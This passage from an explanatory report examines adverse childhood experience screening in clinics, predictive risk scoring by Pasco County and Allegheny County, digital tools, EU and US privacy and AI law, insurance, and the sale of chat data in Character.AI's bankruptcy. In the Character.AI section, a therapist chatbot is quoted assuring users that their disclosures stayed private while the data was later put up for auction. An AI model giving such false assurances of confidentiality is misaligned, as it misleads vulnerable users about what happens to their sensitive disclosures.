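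Parents also have reason to be careful with their answers, because doctors must report suspected abuse. *The California adverse childhood experiences screening roll-out* (Viglione, Soon and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 82 primary care providers, one of whom wrote that a parent had answered "no" to everything on paper but was willing to talk about it in the examination room. In a randomised study at a children's clinic in Oakland, families asked only for the total number of adversities disclosed one more, on average, than families asked to mark each item. The total is less threatening to give, but the doctor can't tell from it whether an adversity was a divorce or a rape.

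Helen Minnis (2026), of the University of Glasgow, warns in *A consideration of screening versus child health surveillance* that without good family support services, an honest answer to a screening question might lead to a child going into care when no serious harm has occurred and help for the parents could have prevented the move.

The most common complaint from clinics is that they have nowhere to send people, and some clinicians told RAND that this made them reluctant to screen. In Viglione's survey, 17 of the 36 providers who ranked the obstacles put an unclear treatment pathway among their top three, though more chose lack of time (30) and lack of staff (25). The survey recruited people through social media and email lists, so its sample may not be typical. Bartlett and Murphey (2019), in *Childhood adversity screenings are just one part of an effective policy response*, write that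 effective therapies for traumatised children exist but that demand far exceeds supply, so young children often wait a long time. The problem may be as bad for adults. In a 2025 review, *Adverse Childhood Experiences (ACEs) Screening in Primary Care Settings for Adults*, 32 of 53 studies reported no service for patients after screening, though some of those clinics may have offered help that the researchers didn't write up.

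### Whether screening improves health

The best evidence on what a flag leads to comes from Kaiser Permanente, the health insurer that took part in the original ACE survey. In June 2022 it introduced screening at 28 of its children's clinics in Southern California, while 64 others carried on as before. *Adverse childhood experiences screening in pediatric primary care* (Negriff, Sidell and colleagues, 2025) compared the two groups, using records on more than 500,000 children. The table shows the percentage of children with each outcome from June to December, adjusted for differences such as age and ethnicity.

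| Outcome | Screening clinics, 2021 and 2022 | Other clinics, 2021 and 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Referral to a social worker | 0.40% → 0.60% | 0.23% → 0.24% |
| Visit to a social worker | 0.49% → 0.60% | 0.29% → 0.31% |
| Visit to behavioural health services | 5.43% → 5.92% | 5.21% → 5.53% |

Referrals to social workers at the screening clinics rose by about half relative to the other clinics (ratio 1.48, confidence interval 1.25 to 1.74). Completed visits also rose slightly more at the screening clinics, but those differences were not statistically significant.

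Critics had feared that screening would swamp mental health services. At Kaiser it clearly didn't, because few of the children who screened positive were referred. Kaiser counted a screening as positive if a child had at least one ACE as well as symptoms, such as anxiety or falling grades, and the paediatrician was supposed to refer every such child to a social worker. The average clinic screened 57% of its children, and 11% of the screenings were positive, so about 6% of all children should have had a referral, but fewer than 1% did. Some may already have been in treatment, some families may have refused, and some doctors may have ignored the procedure. Most positive screenings seem to have led to no recorded action.

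How a clinic handles the referral may matter more than the flag. An earlier Kaiser study, *Assessment of Screening for Adverse Childhood Experiences* (2022), compared two versions of the process. In the newer one, a social worker assessed the family and called the mental health service with them, and completed visits increased significantly.

RAND's *Examining the Implementation and Impact of Pediatric ACE Screening* (July 2026) found a more favourable result. Over the 12 months after screening, children screened at Californian clinics had better results for healthcare use and quality of care than similar children who were not screened. However, the children were not randomly assigned to screening. Parents who bring a child to check-ups, where screening takes place, may also be better at keeping other appointments, and matching can only partly correct for that. Better healthcare use and quality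 of care also do not necessarily mean that the children were healthier. The network that runs ACEs Aware's training paid for the evaluation.

Only seven of the 58 studies in McBain's review were randomised, and few measured health. In one, the programme multiplied the odds of a referral by 6.7. In another, patients had significantly lower odds of sick visits, emergency visits and hospital stays, which is the most encouraging result so far. That programme also trained staff, so the benefit may not have come from the questionnaire. McBain and colleagues rated most of the evidence as weak, though they found no sign that screening did harm. The state of California funded their review.

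A convincing trial would have to be very large. Suppose that 20% of a clinic's patients will develop depression, that screening flags 11% of patients, and that treatment cuts the flagged patients' risk from 40% to 30%. Even with such a good treatment, depression in the whole clinic would fall by only 1.1 percentage points, and researchers would need roughly 20,000 patients in each group to detect the change reliably. They would also need a third group in which everyone is offered help without filling out a questionnaire. Otherwise they might credit the score with a benefit that came from the help.

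Without such trials, professional bodies have mostly advised against routine screening. The American College of Preventive Medicine supports research on ACEs but not individual screening. Sherin and colleagues based this position on eight systematic reviews, six of which they graded as "critically low" in quality. In *Screening for Adverse Childhood Experiences*, a critical appraisal by CDC scientists and paediatricians, Austin, Anderson and colleagues (2024) concluded that the benefits of screening could not be assumed to outweigh the harms. In its summary of the appraisal, the American Academy of Pediatrics notes that no established threshold exists for referring a patient, and that no research had shown that screening improves access to services or health. RAND's 2026 results provide some evidence on access, but not on health.

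Most of these critics still want doctors to know about their patients' childhoods. Minnis encourages clinicians to ask about maltreatment where it is relevant, and contrasts a national screening programme with the regular checks that British health visitors carry out on young children. She describes a composite Scottish case in which a neighbour reports a mother for being drunk while looking after her toddler. The social worker, family doctor, health visitor and nursery compare what they have noticed, without calculating a score. The mother gets treatment for her drinking, and the girl catches up in her speech. The case is only an illustration, and such systems often work less smoothly, but it shows that responding to adversity requires shared observations and treatment, and a questionnaire provides very little of either.

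### Schoolchildren listed as likely offenders

The clearest documented case of authorities using childhood adversity against children comes from Pasco County, Florida. In November 2020, Neil Bedi and Kathleen McGrory reported in the Tampa Bay Times that the sheriff's office kept a list of schoolchildren it thought might become criminals. The office combined its own files with records from the school district and the state's child welfare agency. Poor grades, absences, suffering abuse and witnessing violence at home all counted against a child. The list included 420 children, and the office did not tell them or their parents.

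According to the office's manual, the aim was to identify young people "destined to a life of crime". When the newspaper asked about the list, the office said it used the information only to help deputies stationed in schools offer mentoring and support. Some deputies may have used it that way, but a school counsellor could have offered the same support without giving a child's history of abuse to the police. No study appears to have tested whether the list predicted crime.

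The sheriff's office kept a separate list of "prolific offenders", based mainly on arrests and police intelligence. Deputies repeatedly visited these people at home, often without any evidence of a new crime. Bedi and McGrory counted at least 21 visits in about five months to a 15-year-old who had stolen motorised bicycles and already had a probation officer.

Four residents sued over these visits in 2021, with the help of the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm. In a settlement in December 2024, the sheriff's office admitted that it violated their constitutional rights and agreed not to revive the programme, which it had already ended. The case concerned the home visits, so it produced no ruling on the use of children's abuse records. The school district had restricted the sheriff's access to student data in 2021, after the newspaper's reports.

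### Scoring families in Allegheny County

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a statistical model much more carefully, and researchers have studied the results. When someone calls the county to say that a parent may be neglecting a child, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county began showing screeners a score from 1 to 20 that reflects how likely the county is to remove a child from the home within two years. The model doesn't use an ACE score, but many of its features overlap with what an ACE score counts, such as earlier reports of maltreatment, a parent's time in jail and treatment for mental illness or addiction. An investigation is the default for the highest scores, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to skip it. The investigator who visits the family doesn't see the score.

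In a 2019 evaluation commissioned by the county, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University reported that a somewhat larger share of investigated children now turned out to need further action, without a general rise in investigations. Accuracy may have fallen slightly for children whose cases the screeners closed. The gap between Black and White children in how often the county opened a case narrowed. These benefits are modest, and the researchers judged need mainly by what the agency did next or by whether someone soon reported the family again.

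The political scientist Virginia Eubanks argued in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that the tool treats using public services as a sign of bad parenting. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined four years of calls. If the county had followed the score alone, the share of children investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for White children. With screeners making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. Screeners told the researchers that they looked at the whole situation, including what the caller had alleged.

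Allegheny uses the score only after someone has reported a concern about a child, whereas in Pasco a child could get onto the list without any allegation. The Allegheny tool also informs a choice that the county has to make anyway, and the alternative is a hurried judgement by a person with the same files. These differences give Allegheny a much better justification than the Pasco sheriff had. But a false alarm can still do harm, because an investigation can frighten a family even if it finds nothing.

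### Apps and chatbots

Digital tools could look for signs of trauma without a questionnaire. *Digital Health Innovations for Screening and Mitigating Mental Health Impacts* (White, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 18 American studies of apps, games and prediction models related to childhood adversity. All 18 reported positive results, which suggests that disappointing studies went unpublished or weren't included in the review.

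Lekkas and Jacobson used smartphone location data to detect PTSD in people who had suffered trauma. People with the disorder often avoid places and situations, so the model used how far from home they went and for how long. White and colleagues write that it diagnosed PTSD correctly more than 80% of the time, but the original paper reports an AUC of 0.82 among 185 women, with a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 80%. If 16% of the people using such an app had PTSD, the figure Bartlett and Murphey give for children after adversity, only about four in ten of its flags would be correct. A person might also stay at home because of a broken leg or a new baby.

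Another study in the review used health records to predict suicidal behaviour in young people, and detected 53% to 62% of cases at a specificity of 90%. If 1% of patients had the outcome, there would be about 17 false alarms for every correct flag. Whether this is acceptable depends on what is done after a flag. A short, kind conversation with 18 teenagers to reach one who is suicidal may well be worthwhile, but an automatic call to the police would not be.

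White and colleagues think digital tools could reach families who can't get to a clinic. Some of the treatments they describe are promising, such as online cognitive behavioural therapy for anxiety, but these help with a child's current symptoms and would work the same way without any information about the child's past. The chat assistant for ACEs that Ammar and Shaban-Nejad built in 2020 was only a prototype. A finished version would have the same problem as Californian clinics, because it could suggest a therapist but couldn't make an appointment available.

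Critics also fear that a company could infer abuse from someone's messages or movements and sell that inference to an insurer or employer. This is technically plausible, but there seems to be no well-documented case involving childhood trauma.

### How a score can do harm

Since nothing Anna does now can lower her ACE score, she can do little to show that her risk has fallen. Staff may come to treat a probability as a fate, which *Developmental literacy and epistemic dignity as primary child protection* (2026) calls "trauma determinism". The Pasco manual is a literal example. In *The Devil is in the Details*, Gerchick and colleagues (2023) criticised Allegheny's use of features that record whether a person has *ever* been in jail or in certain county programmes. A mother who recovered from addiction ten years ago can't remove such a feature from her file, even if she has been an excellent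 parent since.

There is much less evidence that labels do harm in clinics. Bartlett and Murphey warn that staff may make false assumptions about a child's prospects, and Meehan and colleagues warn of stigma when a clinic labels patients "high-risk" and has nothing to offer them. Both concerns are reasonable, but the surveys of patients mostly measured comfort during the visit, so they could not show whether a teacher or doctor later expected less of a child with a high score. A trial could test this by giving professionals identical case histories with and without an ACE score.

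A score can also discourage people from using their own judgement, though the best evidence on this is fairly reassuring. For a time, a technical fault caused Allegheny's system to display wrong scores for some calls. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that screeners changed their decisions in response to the tool, but were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They could still see the family's records and the caller's allegation, which probably helped. A busy medical assistant who sees only an ACE score of 4 has much less to go on, and nobody seems to have run a similar test with ACE scores. In California, 35% of people who completed the training said they planned to change their treatment approach based on a patient's score and risk of toxic stress, but this doesn't show whether they would use the score thoughtfully or rely on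 it blindly.

Information given for one purpose can be used for another. Pasco's sheriff's office looked for future criminals using child welfare and school records that existed to protect and educate children. California's billing codes could make similar reuse easier, because a "high risk" code is simpler to extract from millions of insurance claims than the conversation behind it. A researcher might use the code to study access to care, and a company might use it to predict costs. There is no public evidence that anyone has used it to deny a patient something. Even innocent reuse would be unreliable, since a "lower risk" code can describe a child with a safe childhood, a child with a frightened parent or a boy like Ben.

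Acting on a score can create records that seem to confirm it. Suppose a score with no predictive value labels 1,000 families "high risk" and another 1,000 "low risk", and 100 families in each group are neglecting a child. The agency investigates all the high-risk families and finds 90 of the 100 cases. It learns of only 30 cases in the low-risk group. Its records now show neglect in 9% of high-risk families and 3% of low-risk ones, so the high-risk families appear three times as likely to neglect a child, even though the true rates are equal. A model retrained on these records will learn to repeat the mistake.

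Pasco's home visits could raise the scores of the people visited. People on the offender list got points for arrests, even when prosecutors dropped the charges, and for being suspects. Deputies who visited them also issued citations for things like overgrown grass. More visits gave deputies more chances to find an offence, and an arrest could then add points. The reporting shows each of these steps, but not how much of anyone's score came from the visits.

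In Allegheny, the risk of a feedback loop arises because the model predicts the county's own decisions. One check is to compare the scores with an outcome that the agency doesn't control. Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2020), some of whom developed the tool, found that children with high scores went to hospital with injuries more often than those with low scores. The score therefore reflects some real danger to children and not only the county's habits. A feedback loop is still possible, because a model can contain useful information and still exaggerate the risk of families whom the county watches closely.

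Acting on the score can also lead a later model to underestimate risk. If a clinic flags children with many ACEs and then helps them effectively, fewer of them will become ill. A model trained on the new data would assign less risk to a high ACE score, and it might stop flagging children who still need that help. To avoid this, the clinic has to record who got help as well as who became ill, which can be hard. Kaiser's researchers could count visits to its own social workers and therapists, but they could not reliably track referrals to outside services such as food banks and parenting classes.

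## Consent, privacy and legal limits

When Anna answers an ACE questionnaire at 45, she discloses private information about other people as well as herself. Three of her four points come from her father's drinking, her mother's mental illness and their divorce. Her mother may never have told anyone outside the family about her suicide attempt, and the clinic records it without asking her permission. Answers to other items on the form can describe crimes that no court has considered.

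The information also stays sensitive for life, because Anna cannot change her childhood the way a bank can replace a stolen card number.

Consent is harder when the patient is a child, because a parent usually gives it and that parent may be the abuser. People also can't give informed consent to questions about childhood adversity unless they first know that doctors must report suspected child abuse, but warning them gives them a reason to deny abuse. When an adult describes abuse from decades ago, the duty to report varies between US states and may depend on whether the abuser still has access to children.

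### Learning about a childhood without asking

People can refuse to fill in a questionnaire more easily than they can stop a model from estimating their answers using data they gave for another purpose, such as phone locations or clinical notes.

Suppose that 27% of an app's users grew up with someone who abused alcohol or drugs, as in the San Diego survey. Suppose too that 10% of those users, and 0.5% of the others, search the app for support groups for relatives of addicts. The probability that someone who makes this search had such a childhood is

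(0.27 × 0.10) / (0.27 × 0.10 + 0.73 × 0.005) = 88%

This would be a very poor screening test because it misses 90% of the people it is meant to identify. It could still be useful to an advertiser, who needs only the people it does identify.

Relatives can also reveal a person's answers. If Anna refuses to use the app but her brother fills in its ACE form, the company learns about the drinking, the mental illness and the divorce. If it also knows that Anna is his sister, it can infer three of her four points. Leaving a question blank doesn't fully protect her either, because a model can treat the blank as a sign of higher risk.

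Anna did not agree to share her history in any of these cases. Asking people to consent to a form therefore protects them only partly, and their protection also depends heavily on what the law lets companies do with inferences.

### The European Union

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent and medical care by staff who have a duty of secrecy. Under the regulation's preamble, health data includes disease risk. A "high risk of depression" that an app calculates from a parent's divorce would be health data, even though the divorce itself is not. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. A company therefore probably can't defend an inference about a user's mental health by saying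 it was only a guess.

Article 10 of the GDPR restricts the use of data on criminal convictions and offences to official authorities and to purposes that a law specifically permits. It is unclear whether a private app may lawfully ask if someone in the user's household went to prison, because the user's consent doesn't remove this restriction and the conviction is another person's.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. When such a decision uses health data, the company needs safeguards for the person and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Showing Anna a risk level on her phone probably has no such effect, but refusing her a therapy appointment because of it might.

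Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, can apply even when a person signs off on the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score can itself be the automated decision if the lender who receives it relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells risk levels to clinics.

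The EU's AI Act adds rules for particular uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine prohibited practices, three of which could involve childhood adversity: exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, and predicting whether an individual will commit a crime. The Act permits "high-risk" uses, the next level down, but imposes duties such as risk management, human oversight and accuracy testing. The Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples that help classify several uses of a trained model that includes ACEs.

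| Use | Status under the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Police predict from profiling alone that a child will become an offender | Prohibited | February 2025 |
| A housing agency treats someone worse because of childhood data from a clinic | Probably prohibited as social scoring | February 2025 |
| A public authority decides who is eligible for a healthcare service | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
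| A life or health insurer assesses or prices an applicant | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| A chatbot sorts contacts with an emergency mental health service by urgency | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| A medical device that needs an outside body's approval uses the model for its medical purpose | High-risk | 2 August 2028 |

Finding people who need preventive care falls outside the category for public services, provided that the result doesn't influence who gets the care. This condition is easy to break. For example, a public clinic with 20 therapy places and 60 flagged patients breaks it by using the model to rank the patients, because the ranking affects who gets therapy.

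The prohibition on exploiting vulnerabilities covers only those due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, and applies only where the exploitation causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A history of abuse is not listed, although PTSD might count as a disability.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act in July 2026 and set the dates for high-risk systems. The rules for public services and insurance had been due to apply in August 2026, but were delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated that month.

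If a company launches a high-risk model before the relevant date, the amended act covers it only after its design changes significantly. A private insurer could therefore keep using a 2027 model for years without complying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The simplest scores may fall outside the EU AI Act. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and a program that adds up ten answers and labels a total of 4 or more "high risk" does only that. The GDPR would still apply to it.

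### The United States

The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), covers health plans, most healthcare providers and the companies that handle data for them. Whether it protects Anna's ten answers depends on who holds them, so it covers them in a hospital's records but not in an app she downloads herself.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can still act against such an app for deceptive practices, such as breaking its promises to users. In 2023 the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the FTC accused it of sharing users' data, including that they had sought therapy, with Facebook and other advertisers. The FTC also requires many health apps to tell users about unauthorised disclosures. That rule covers an app only if it can draw data from more than one source, such as the user's answers and a fitness tracker,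 so an app that only uses a questionnaire might not be covered.

Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act protects health information that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning, and requires the company to get signed permission before selling it. It is one of the few American laws that directly cover the support-group search in the example above.

Companies also need a parent's verified permission to share data about children under 13. Texas bars digital services from sharing or selling any minor's identifying data without a parent's permission, according to the Texas Attorney General. Both rules assume that the parent is protecting the child. If the abuse happened at home, they may give the abuser control of the data about it. The rules also don't protect Anna, because the information is about a child but the user is an adult.

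Whether software is a medical device depends mainly on its intended use. Federal law defines a device broadly enough to include software for diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease. In 2016, Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has no connection with disease. It also excluded software that supports a health professional's decision, as long as the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendation. A doctor could do this for an ACE count, which can be checked by hand, but would struggle to do it for a model made of hundreds of decision trees.

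Several states passed laws on AI in mental health care in 2025:

- Illinois prohibits companies from offering therapy through AI. Licensed therapists may use AI for support tasks, but it may not make therapeutic decisions on its own or talk to clients as a therapist would. Fines go up to $10,000 per violation.
- Nevada prohibits companies from claiming that their AI can provide professional mental health care.
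- Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and restricts the sale and sharing of what users tell them.

These laws mostly concern chatbots that act as therapists. A form that calculates a score and offers general information probably doesn't count as therapy, but an app that then discussed Anna's father with her might.

### Insurance

ACE scores are weak predictors for individuals, but they can still be useful to an insurer. In the BRFSS example, 40% of people with a score of 4 or more had a depression diagnosis, compared with 14% of the rest. If each case cost an insurer $1,000 a year, the expected cost would be $400 per person in the first group and $140 in the second. The insurer can cover its costs without knowing who will claim by charging everyone in the first group more, including the 60% without a diagnosis.

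American health insurers mostly can't use adverse childhood experiences to set premiums. Under the Affordable Care Act, insurers that sell to individuals and small employers may vary premiums only by age, tobacco use, location and family size, with exceptions such as short-term plans. A 2008 law on genetic discrimination also bars health insurers from using family medical history, which would include a mother's depression. Health plans can't reward members for completing a questionnaire that asks about that history.

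That law doesn't cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. Anna has less protection there, because those insurers can generally use medical information that predicts claims. Many states forbid them to penalise someone for having been a victim of domestic abuse, but usually let them consider an illness that the abuse caused. An insurer might therefore be allowed to charge Anna more for depression that followed from her father's insults, though not for the insults themselves.

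The AI Act doesn't prohibit such pricing in Europe. One of the Commission's examples of a high-risk system is a model that reviews life insurance applications using health status and family history. Hadjistyllis (2026) writes for European actuaries in *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* that the Commission's guidelines, then in draft, will determine whether the act covers insurers' pricing models. The Commission places software that checks claims outside the insurance category, so a model that searched for undisclosed trauma after Anna claimed for depression might avoid the high-risk duties.

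The GDPR requires a legal basis for using health data, often explicit consent. But consent gives applicants little power if refusing means going without life insurance.

### The same ten questions in an app and a hospital

A wellbeing app might ask the ten ACE questions and tell users whether their risk is low, medium or high. A hospital might use the same questions and cutoffs. Their main duties differ as follows.

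| | App maker | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| EU, basis for using the answers | Usually explicit consent | Usually medical care under a duty of secrecy |
| EU, request to delete them | Must normally comply if the user withdraws consent | May have to keep medical records for years |
| US, privacy | FTC rules, state laws and its own promises | HIPAA |
| US, selling the answers | Depends on the state and on its promises | Needs the patient's written permission in most cases |
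| US, suspected child abuse | Usually no duty, except in states where everyone must report | Clinicians must report |

The app's legal status depends heavily on its wording, even when the underlying calculation is the same. If it tells Anna that she has a high risk of depression, its maker is claiming to predict a disease and may need to treat the app as a medical device in both the EU and the US. If it tells her only that she has had a hard childhood and might enjoy a breathing exercise, it looks more like a wellness product.

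Suppose the maker replaces the count with a trained model and sells the app in the EU as a medical device. Under EU device law, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs approval from an outside body. From August 2028, such an app would also be a high-risk AI system. Its maker would have to document the training data, test the model's accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. A hospital using the app would have to follow the instructions, assign trained staff to oversee it and keep its logs.

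If a hospital gives an app to its own patients and the app's maker handles their data on the hospital's behalf, HIPAA applies to the maker too. A user who found the same app in an app store would not have this protection.

The hospital's stronger duties can work against the patient. A teenager who reports being beaten may set off an investigation she didn't want. Her parents can usually see her medical record, although HIPAA lets a hospital refuse them access if it reasonably suspects abuse and believes that refusing is in her interest. The app may tell nobody, which keeps her secret but leaves her without help. Privacy law also does little to ensure that a "high" risk level means anything, because HIPAA requires a hospital to store the score securely but not to show that it predicts later health.

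### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Character.AI runs chatbots that play characters, including therapists and doctors. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and put its assets up for sale.

Many Character.AI users had reason to think that their chats were private. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a therapist character that told testers, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." But *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" and asked for an independent privacy ombudsman to advise the court. An ombudsman took up the role on 18 November.

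The first public bid for the platform was $10 million. It came from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company that had existed for one day when Character.AI chose its offer. The judge let the bid open the auction on condition that its backer's name became public. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, identifies the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

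In November, 42 attorneys general objected to the terms of a planned auction of Character.AI users' private chats. The sale covered chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). Some chats were about self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. The data linked each chat to the user's profile and internet address, and to a risk score if Character.AI had flagged the user. Under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have had to follow the old privacy policy or honour deletion requests, and could have resold the data. *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) reports a warning from the Consumer Federation of America that advertising companies and data brokers could exploit the chats.

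The attorneys general asked the court to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from the sale, and they seem to have partly succeeded. Character.AI announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs had won the platform with a bid of over $32 million, in a deal that excluded the accounts and data of users under 18 (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Character.AI said that the buyer would keep the service running and was committed to its privacy standards, and it denied that this was a sale to a data buyer. As of 5 December, the court had not approved the deal, and a hearing was due on the 7th and 8th.

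The exclusion depends on the user's age, so the data may still include chats from a 14-year-old who registered as an adult. It will also include those of a 45-year-old who told a therapist character about her father's drinking during her childhood, because her account belongs to an adult. Her chat history, including anything she said about her parents, will go to the new owner.

The sale also includes the company's AI models. Jones points out that deleting minors' chats does not necessarily remove them from models trained on them, since people can sometimes recover personal information from a model. The attorneys general also wanted the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data from the sale. They cited cases in which the FTC ordered companies to destroy such models, including a 2022 order against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that collected data from children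 under 13.

States had raised similar concerns when the DNA-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Bankrupt 23andMe Needs Security Examiner for Data, 27 States Say* describes their demands for strict safeguards on the company's genetic data. Like a childhood history, a genome is permanent and reveals information about relatives, including those who never became customers.

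A wellbeing app could avoid much of the privacy risk by scoring the ten adverse childhood experience (ACE) answers on the user's phone and never sending them to the company. Adding them up takes almost no computing power. The company would then have no ACE answers to sell if it failed.
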